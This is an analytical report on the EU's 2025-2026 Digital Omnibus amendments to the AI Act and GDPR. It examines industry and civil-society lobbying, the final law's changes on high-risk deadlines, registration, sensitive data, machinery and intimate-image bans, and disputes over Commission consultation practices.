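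The start date for the high-risk duties was the most debated AI topic. Most business respondents, especially large ones, wanted to change it. Some asked for a grace period, usually of a year, in which authorities would not impose penalties. Others wanted the duties to start 6 to 24 months after the standards were ready. Makers of medical devices, machinery, trains and cars tended to prefer separate timetables or rules for their own sectors. Almost all the non-governmental organisations that replied opposed a delay, arguing that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

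Small companies often asked for different things from large ones. Many wanted guidance, support tools and subsidised assessments rather than changes to the law. Many small business associations also warned against changing rules that had helped their members compete on equal terms.

### The Commission's case for changing the Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several existing laws. A companion proposal covered the GDPR and other data laws.

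The Commission's strongest argument was about timing. CEN and CENELEC had not finished the standards for high-risk systems, and many governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise companies or approve testing bodies. From August 2026, a company selling a hiring tool would have had to check its data for bias without a standard to show how. It could legally have used its own method, but probably at a higher cost. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, and a fifth of those who answered expected their costs to rise by at least 80% without standards or similar tools. Only 44 companies took part, so the percentage is weak evidence, but the missing standards were a real problem, whether or not companies on the standards committee had helped cause the delay.

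The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also promises to deal with overlapping duties. A medical device that uses AI has to comply with medical device law as well as the AI Act, and often with the GDPR. Respondents of every type complained about this overlap. The Commission responded largely by promising twelve sets of guidelines, which need no change in the law.

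The argument about small firms was weaker. In a separate panel of 106 small and medium-sized companies, the most common difficulty was uncertainty about which rules applied to them (30%), ahead of access to standards and guidance (18%). A delay does little to reduce that uncertainty unless someone uses the time to clarify which rules apply. The Commission did propose simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized companies. It also wanted to extend some of their privileges, such as shorter technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", which have up to 750 employees.

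The Commission admitted that it had no reliable figures on costs because most of the Act did not yet apply. At a meeting in September, one business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 for every high-risk project. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had estimated a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a company that followed normal business procedures. Officials did not determine which estimate was more accurate. They estimated that the proposal would save €297 million to €433 million but did not carry out an impact assessment for it, which drew complaints.

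### Eight changes and the lobby papers

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared eight changes from the two omnibus proposals with quotations from lobby papers. Five changes concerned data protection and cookies, and three the AI Act. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, counts seven of the eight as closely aligned with the positions of big technology companies. The exception would make it easier to let a computer decide on a loan or a dismissal, a change the two groups thought resulted mainly from lobbying by insurers.

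The AI Act examples are fairly convincing matches. Google had asked the Commission to let developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias "across all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Commission proposed this. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had asked it to stop requiring providers to register systems they judged not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed that too. Most of the papers predate the proposal, and many are public submissions to the call for evidence, which anyone can check.

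But this method cannot show how successful industry was, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl started with changes that companies liked and then looked for companies that had asked for them. Seven out of eight is therefore a share of the changes they selected, not of the requests industry made. Measuring the share of requests that the Commission accepted would require listing the requests first, as Logeart did with the comments on other Commission rules.

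The Commission's proposal rejected or only partly met several industry requests. Meta wanted the Commission to pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act, and the chief executives wanted to suspend the duties for general-purpose models. The proposal did neither. Some large companies, most of them from outside Europe, asked for a different threshold for models with systemic risk, but the Commission kept the existing one. DigitalEurope wanted high-risk duties to start at least twelve months after the standards appeared. The Commission proposed six months for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and twelve only for AI in regulated products.

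The selection may also have left out matches. Businesses had asked for the AI Office to supervise more systems in place of national authorities, and the Commission proposed this, but it is not among the eight. Many governments also wanted this change because they lacked money and experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not set out rules for deciding when a Commission proposal closely matched a lobbying request. Google had asked for companies to be allowed to refuse people's requests to see their own data if answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abused this right for purposes other than data protection. Both ideas weaken the right, but only Google's would let companies refuse an honest request because it took too much effort to answer. The German government had also lobbied for a limit on abuse, though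 the two groups argue that technology companies were behind its position.

Even a perfect match between two texts would not show why the Commission wrote what it did. Public authorities also told the Commission that the high-risk timetable was a problem, and the standards would have been late no matter who had lobbied.

### From the proposal to the law

The amendments that members of Parliament presented in February 2026 showed that centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the Act, while progressive groups wanted to strengthen enforcement and undo most of the Commission's proposal (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*).

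Technology companies were talking to right-wing members of the European Parliament more than before. By January, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had counted 38 meetings since the 2024 election between Meta and members of three groups that they describe as far right, compared with one in the previous term. The rise is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Parliament only required all members to publish such meetings towards the end of the previous term, and the three groups had gained seats since.

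Parliament agreed its position on 26 March and the trilogues began the same day, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Negotiators hoped to finish in late April but could not agree on AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026) presents it mainly as a relaxation of industry's obligations, with a ban on sexualised deepfakes added.

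Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). More than a quarter of the members taking part abstained, a much larger share than for the original Act in 2024. The text became Parliament's first-reading position, replacing the March amendments (European Parliament, 2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the Council adopted it on 29 June and that it entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk duties would otherwise have started six days later.

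The deadline probably affected the bargaining. If the talks had failed, the Act of 2024 would have applied unchanged and on its original schedule, so companies and governments that wanted more time had the most to lose. This may have helped members remove other parts of the proposal that they disliked.

### What became of five changes

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the positions of industry and civil society and with the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

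| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Industry | Civil society | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Once standards or other tools are ready, with final deadlines | Delay, often until a year after the standards | No delay | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Registration of systems exempted under Article 6(3) | Abolished | Abolish | Keep | Kept, with a shorter form |
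| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allowed for all AI where "necessary" | The same | No weaker privacy rules | Allowed for all AI where "strictly necessary" |
| Industrial machinery | Stays under the Act | Rules for each sector | No less protection | Moved to machinery law |
| AI-made intimate images | Nothing | No request in the Commission's summary | No request in the Commission's summary | Banned |

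#### The delay

The duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Commission had proposed these dates as final deadlines, with an earlier start if standards and other tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council removed the possibility of an earlier start. This change made the delay slightly better for industry than the proposal, though it was shorter than the two years the chief executives had requested.

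Companies' actual preparation time depends on when the standards are ready. In *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), Morgan Lewis expected many of them towards the end of 2026. That would leave companies about eleven months before the first compliance date, close to the year DigitalEurope wanted.

The delay will also have a permanent effect, because more systems will reach the market before the duties start. Under the 2024 Act, most of these systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The new law clarifies that the exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully sold at least one before the duties start. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the duties. The exemption will be less useful for software that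 providers often redesign.

Industry did less well on watermarks. The Commission had proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their systems' output in a way that machines can detect. Parliament and the Council brought the deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

#### Registration under Article 6(3)

Under the 2024 Act, a provider that used the Article 6(3) exemption still had to register its system in an EU database. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that abolishing registration would remove any possibility of public oversight. That was an exaggeration, because providers would still have had to write down their reasons for using the exemption and show them to an authority on request, although an authority could hardly request them if it did not know the system existed.

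The Commission expected very little benefit from this change. The Jacques Delors Centre cites the Commission's estimate that companies would save €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total, and notes that the estimate left out the extra cost to authorities of finding systems without a register. Civil society organisations strongly opposed the change, and the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the duty to register. Parliament and the Council kept it, dropping only a few items from the registration form, such as a scanned copy of any certificate.

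This is one of the clearer cases in the Act's history of civil society getting what it wanted against organised industry. It is less certain that civil society caused the result, because the savings were so small that members of Parliament and governments had little reason to defend the Commission's proposal.

#### Sensitive data

The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The new law extends this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, had asked for the wider scope. A bank could now use customers' ethnicity to test whether a marketing model treats some groups worse, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

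Businesses had also asked to replace the Act's test of "strictly necessary" with "necessary", and the Commission proposed this. The data protection authorities called for strict limits to prevent abuse. Parliament and the Council restored "strictly necessary", so industry got the wider scope it had asked for but not the looser test. The standards committee had already struggled to define "strictly necessary", and more organisations will now have to interpret it.

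Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described the proposed change as using people's sensitive data to train AI. The final text is narrower and lets organisations use the data only to detect and correct bias. They may not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

#### Machinery

Under the final law, a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close will follow the EU's machinery regulation instead of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission had not proposed to take machinery out of the Act, but it must now write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

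Respondents from the machinery sector had asked for something like this when they called for sectoral rules. The sector got more than the Commission had proposed, but industry as a whole got less than the centrist and conservative members had sought. For example, medical devices and toys stay under the Act, though the Commission can lift particular duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. How much machinery makers have gained will depend on how closely the Commission copies the Act's requirements.

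The law also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

#### Intimate images

The ban on AI-made intimate images was also missing from the Commission's proposal, and the Commission's summary of its call for evidence mentions no request for one. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system intended to "undress" people in photographs without their consent. They also may not sell a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly do this, unless they have taken reasonable precautions, such as adding filters and training the model to refuse. Businesses and public bodies may not use any AI system for this purpose either, but the Act does not cover individuals who use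 AI for purely private purposes.

The wording gives developers some protection, because they do not have to make misuse impossible and what counts as reasonable can depend on whether a model is open-source. That may reflect lobbying, or simply the difficulty of writing a ban that does not also cover medical software or ordinary photo editors.

#### How the January comparison looks against the law

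Of the three AI Act changes that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had examined, the delay became law in full, the change on sensitive data became law in part, and Parliament and the Council rejected the change on registration. The two groups had analysed the Commission's proposal, which they urged Parliament to reject, so their "seven of eight" figure does not measure what industry got in the final law. The figure also omits industry's gain on machinery, which was not in the proposal.

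Industry also got less than the Commission had proposed on another change, which was not among the eight. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and estimated that this would save companies €222.75 million a year. The final law keeps a weaker duty to "take measures to support" such knowledge, without requiring any particular level.

The main changes for developers of general-purpose models concern supervision. The AI Office becomes solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own models. The Commission also loses its power to give the code of practice general validity across the EU, a power the European Ombudsman had been asking about since February.

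### Complaints that it did too little

Some critics thought the amendments had barely helped business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act regulates too much and its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the EU has only given itself more time. The law firm Morgan Lewis similarly told companies to treat the amendments as a deadline extension, not a material relaxation of their duties.

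This is mostly right about the uses listed in the Act. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to meet nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have had to meet in August 2026. It is less right about machinery, or about systems that reach the market before the new dates and never have to comply.

Business representatives also complained about the simplification drive as a whole. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and they commonly found the drive too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints covered about a dozen omnibus proposals, on subjects from defence to chemicals, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act in particular.

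The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of its digital laws in a "fitness check", which it plans to adopt in the first quarter of 2027. The review gives companies another opportunity to ask for changes to the high-risk duties, months before they have to comply with any of them.

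## Data law and the dispute over how the EU consults, 2025 to 2026

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR on 19 November 2025 without a full impact assessment. Six days later the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three earlier sets of proposals, which it had also treated as urgent. None concerned technology, but the Commission took similar shortcuts with its digital laws. It has since revised its consultation rules, and critics fear the revision will make the shortcuts normal.

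### The Ombudsman's finding

The Commission's Better Regulation rules require it to assess and consult on significant proposals, but allow exceptions for reasons such as "political urgency". The Commission used this exception for two proposals on migrant smuggling in 2023 and for a 2024 law that gave farmers more flexibility on environmental rules. It used it again in February 2025 for Omnibus I, which reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage. Civil society organisations complained about all three cases.

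The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) objects that the rules never define urgency, so the Commission's leaders could call anything urgent. The Commission could show the Ombudsman only an email that gave no reason for skipping the assessment for Omnibus I, and it had no written decision for the other two cases. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, to comment on Omnibus I. Officials consulted only the four main farming organisations on the farm law, and published the supporting evidence seven months after Parliament and the Council had adopted the law.

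The Commission replied that the rules are internal tools, not binding law, and expressly allow exceptions. It said that farmers' protests had partly turned violent and might have got out of hand. It argued that Omnibus I was urgent because companies would soon have to comply with duties it wanted to postpone and simplify. It pointed out that Parliament and the Council had passed the farm law within two months, with no substantial changes.

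The quick vote shows that politicians agreed the matter was urgent, but it does not explain why officials had no time to call an environmental group. Anjinho made much the same point. The approaching deadline for companies was a real problem, but it was a better reason to postpone their duties than to cut them permanently.

Anjinho recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who grants each exception and why, and keep consulting a range of groups even in urgent cases. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and her finding did not affect the validity of the laws.

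### The revised rules

The Commission had already announced in October 2025 that it would revise the Better Regulation rules, so the finding affected the revision's content but did not cause it. A four-week call for evidence opened on 7 January 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier*, 2026). The day after it closed, more than 50 academics led by Alberto Alemanno, a professor at HEC Paris, protested that the plan would let the Commission sidestep impact assessments and public consultations (Agence Europe, *Some 50 academics denounce attempt by European Commission to “institutionalise deregulation”*).

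The April 2026 plan would have the European Commission consult the public only once on each initiative. Under the plan, a situation is urgent when the EU must act swiftly to prevent significant harm, meet a legal obligation or "seize a critical opportunity". Officials will consider crises, legal deadlines, the consequences of waiting, and the "political context".

For an urgent proposal with significant effects, officials will still write an impact assessment where feasible and will, in principle, run a call for evidence. In exceptional cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive these steps, but officials must then publish a shorter analysis within three months of the proposal. Even without urgency, the Commission may cut the twelve-week questionnaire to six weeks if it also consults in other ways.

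The Commission says the result will be more impact assessments. Michael Wimmer, the Commission's director for simplification, wrote in a letter quoted by The Good Lobby that shortcuts for urgent cases would stay "strictly limited and properly documented" and that "no single group can dominate policymaking".

In Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), Alemanno, who founded The Good Lobby, objects that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will check the evidence for an urgent proposal but not whether the proposal is urgent. The Commission will also decide for itself which proposals are "targeted" and so need only a lighter assessment. Omnibus I, which the Commission presented as simplification, removed many companies from the rules altogether.

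Anjinho closed her inquiry in June 2026 without deciding whether the Commission had done enough. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she calls "political context" too vague and worries that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. She also doubts that a call for evidence can adequately replace consultation, because it comes before officials have worked out their preferred options, so companies and charities can comment on the problem but not on the solution.

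The revision has critics beyond the campaigners who want stricter laws. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, a paper from a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the Commission has misdiagnosed what is wrong with EU lawmaking. In *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026), the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supports simpler rules but wants stronger evidence and clearer safeguards.

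By early December 2026 the Commission had a new Better Regulation handbook. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, said the handbook "weakens scrutiny" and embeds corporate influence in the Commission's rulebook (quoted in Penfrat, 2026).

### A roundtable by invitation

The dispute is partly about "reality checks", meetings at which officials ask selected participants how a law works in practice. A June 2026 open letter published by the digital-rights group epicenter.works (2026) complains that the Commission usually invites only businesses. The Commission says the meetings complement public consultation. For Omnibus I, however, it held a reality check and a roundtable with commissioners in February 2025 but no public consultation.

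Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a study for Transparency International EU, give the fullest account of who attended the roundtable of 6 February. They analysed the list of participants, which the Commission released 17 months after the event, after they appealed against its first response to their request for documents. They combined the list with published records of meetings held by the Commission and members of Parliament up to October 2026.

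The list has 110 organisations. At least two thirds represented business, and 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Excluding EU-level associations, the participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states, and there were as many organisations linked to the United States as there were from Spain or the Netherlands. Twelve participants were not in the Transparency Register.

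Small companies were also scarce in the meeting records, although the Commission had justified Omnibus I largely as relief for them. They and their associations accounted for less than 4% of the meetings held by simplification commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, his advisers and Parliament's rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn. Non-governmental organisations accounted for less than 10%.

An open call can produce a mix like the roundtable's, even though these figures look bad for the Commission. The table gives rounded percentages for the roundtable and for two calls for evidence that anyone could answer.

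| Event | Who could take part | Participants | Business | Civil society, including trade unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnibus I roundtable, February 2025 | Invited organisations | 110 | At least 67 | About 12 (self-declared NGOs only) |
| Digital omnibus call, autumn 2025 | Anyone | 512 | 63 | 13 |
| Better Regulation call, January 2026 | Anyone | 288 | 42 | 30 |

The roundtable and the open call on digital laws had almost the same balance of participants, so inviting people does not necessarily make the balance more lopsided than a short, technical call would. But anyone could reply to the open call, and anyone can read what Google or a trade association wrote in it. People outside the roundtable could not respond to what participants said there, and the Commission could not explain to Anjinho how it had chosen whom to invite.

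Kergueno and colleagues also argue that the roundtable favoured organisations that were already well connected. Its participants make up about 0.5% of registered organisations but had more than 10% of the Commission's published lobby meetings. But that count runs from December 2024 to October 2026, mostly after the roundtable. Many registered organisations also probably never ask for a meeting, so the contrast is less striking than it looks.

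The study offers weaker evidence that the roundtable itself got the participants what they wanted. The final directive, adopted in February 2026, covers fewer companies and drops the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues say this closely reflects the demands of a narrow set of industry voices. But Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had announced the omnibus in November 2024, and the Commission presented it only 20 days after the roundtable, so officials must have written much of it before the participants met.

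ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later said that the law on checking suppliers had been "modified because of our advocacy". Like Google's remark about delaying the ePrivacy Regulation, this shows what the company wanted but not that it caused the change. Several governments also wanted the law cut back.

### Two open calls

The Digital Fairness Act is a planned consumer law on manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features such as endless scrolling. Its call for evidence in 2025 drew 4,325 replies. Markeviciute calls this a record in *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?*, but it can only have been a record for this type of consultation, since the earlier consultation on the REACH chemicals law drew more.

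Markeviciute credits the high number largely to "hundreds of gamers", but hundreds would be a minority of 4,325, and she does not say what most of them wanted. Among organisations, she found the usual division, with most business associations against the law and most campaign groups for it. European companies such as Spotify, Vinted and Ryanair also warned of over-regulation. She was not a neutral observer, because her own organisation had sent in a critical reply.

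She also complains that the separate questionnaire allowed detailed answers mainly from people who agreed the law was necessary. Critics had said the same of Parliament's robotics questionnaire in 2017. If she is right, the call for evidence, which has no set questions, was the fairer place for opponents to reply.

The call on copyright and AI closed in June 2026 with only 432 replies. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) classifies them all, using a language model to read the comments and 339 attached papers. Open Future, a think tank that favours open access to knowledge, also replied to the call. It warns that its counts are reliable as a guide to the broad direction of the replies, but not as exact totals.

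Rightsholders, such as publishers, record companies and the societies that collect royalties, sent 241 of the replies. Libraries, researchers and open-knowledge groups sent 65, AI and technology companies and their associations sent 33, and individual citizens sent 23. EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC did not reply.

#### What the rightsholders and developers wanted

Under a 2019 directive, AI developers may copy publicly available works for training unless the rightsholder has opted out. Most technology respondents wanted to keep or clarify this rule, but Meta wanted to abolish the opt-out. The largest group of rightsholders wanted to make opt-outs easier to enforce, while others, led by film and television companies and collecting societies, wanted to require a licence for any AI training. Only the licence requirement would protect a photographer who had never heard of the opt-out.

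The most popular concrete demand, with 185 replies in favour, was for developers to disclose every work they had used. Open Future recommends that the Commission build on this demand because it had broad support and little opposition. But 172 of the 185 replies came from rightsholders. Only 13 replies preferred summaries instead, partly because few technology companies took part.

Support for shared registries and other systems for identifying works is better evidence of agreement. In total, 155 replies supported such systems, including some from rightsholders, technology companies, academics and public authorities, and 25 opposed them. A few replies also proposed compromises. Mistral, for example, proposed that AI companies pay a levy on their commercial revenue in return for access to training material. Only seven replies supported such a levy, so an official who just counted replies would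 miss the proposal.

#### How much a reply should count

Many individuals replied to the Digital Fairness Act consultation, but hardly any replied to the copyright call, although many artists and writers feel strongly about AI. This suggests that the number of individual replies depends more on whether anyone mobilises people than on how much a law would affect them.

Counting replies also treats organisations oddly. Identical messages from 500 gamers count as 500 replies, but a letter from an association with 500 member companies counts as one. Officials learn one argument from each. The gamers' replies do usefully show that many people cared enough to write, but not that most players agree with them.

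It makes more sense for officials to list the different arguments, note which kinds of respondent support each one, check the evidence for it, and ask who did not respond. The Commission's own categories are not much help in identifying kinds of respondent. In the copyright call, some collecting societies had registered as companies and others as non-governmental organisations or "other". Using those labels would have made civil society look larger and more favourable to strict copyright than it was.

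### The dispute over EU funding of civil society

Markeviciute describes the groups that supported the Digital Fairness Act as "publicly funded NGOs". The phrase comes from a wider dispute that became prominent in early 2025, when centre-right members of Parliament accused the Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby for its own green policies. They objected mainly to grants from LIFE, the EU's environment programme. In their view, the Commission could use such grants to make its proposals appear to have public support, and taxpayers should not have to fund one side of a political argument.

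In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some of the work programmes attached to these grants had contained "undue lobbying activities". The European Court of Auditors reported the same month on EU funding for non-governmental organisations, which totalled €7.4 billion in the main internal policy areas from 2021 to 2023. Most of this money was unrelated to lobbying and went to areas such as research, migration and regional development. The auditors found that the EU had no reliable overview of the money and that the Commission had not properly disclosed some of the lobbying it funded.

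The groups replied that they choose their own positions and that the LIFE programme is explicitly meant to support organisations involved in developing EU policy. They also argued that without public money, business would dominate Brussels even more than it does. The auditors mostly criticised how the Commission disclosed the funding and did not conclude that groups receiving grants should stop lobbying.

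The critics have a point about disclosure, as the auditors also suggested in their earlier report on the Transparency Register. But funding does not make an argument wrong, including when technology companies fund a think tank. A Commission grant gives more reason to suspect a group that supports the Commission than one that opposes it, and many digital-rights groups spent 2026 fighting the Commission's changes to the GDPR.

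### The GDPR amendments

The companion to the AI omnibus would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. It has moved more slowly than the AI changes, which are already law. Its most disputed part concerns the use of personal data to train AI.

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. A developer that wants to train a chatbot on old social media posts has to weigh these interests itself, and an authority or court may disagree with the result. The Commission proposed to state in the law that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but developers would still have to weigh it against the person's interests.

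Supporters say this would give developers legal certainty and help Europe compete. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said as early as September 2025 that he wanted to give AI the training data it needs while respecting authors' rights.

The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, thinks the Council's version is much worse than the Commission's. noyb's *KI*, published in September 2026, discusses a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council presidency. As noyb reads it, companies would generally no longer have to ask for consent or weigh people's interests case by case, even for people who had never been their customers. Schrems called it "digital expropriation". noyb also published German proposals to limit people's rights to be told how AI companies use their data and to have false data corrected.

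noyb argues that the change would mainly help American companies, which already hold most of the data. This is a strong objection to the competitiveness argument. A clearer rule would save a European start-up some legal fees, but it would not give the start-up twenty years of Facebook posts.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Tomas Rudl reported in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's running coverage of the package, that governments wanted to open up personal data for AI training and weaken data protection. noyb's description came from its criticism of an earlier draft, so it may not fit every detail of the agreed text.

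#### From the Cypriot to the Irish presidency

In early 2026, however, when Cyprus held the Council presidency, several governments had tried to undo parts of the Commission's proposal. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), a report for LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an email that Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries sent to a Danish official that March. The lobbyist had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the proposals and asked for time to discuss it.

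Duffy blames the Council's reversal on a large lobbying campaign by technology companies, with German and Irish support. The email shows that Meta was following the closed talks and wanted access. It does not show that the Danish official agreed to help or that Denmark changed its position. Wildberger had promised developers more data two months before the Commission's proposal, so lobbying in 2026 cannot explain his view, though earlier lobbying might.

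The change of presidency is a simpler explanation for at least part of the reversal. Ireland took over from Cyprus in July and began drafting the compromises. Ireland also hosts the European headquarters of Meta, Google and other large technology companies, which gives its government an economic reason to help them even without lobbying. But Ireland could not adopt the text without the support of enough other governments.

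Not every part of the Commission's proposal suited industry. One article might have freed people from most cookie banners, but by June, after heavy lobbying, the Council planned to delete it. Netzpolitik.org reported that Google and the German government both wanted to keep the banners.

The package could also affect people with no interest in AI. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to find out what data the company held on them and to defend their rights at work. The Commission's proposed limit on abusive requests could make this harder. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by netzpolitik.org in November, concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

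Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely on the package in early October. Trilogues cannot begin until Parliament has a position, so the GDPR remains unchanged for now.
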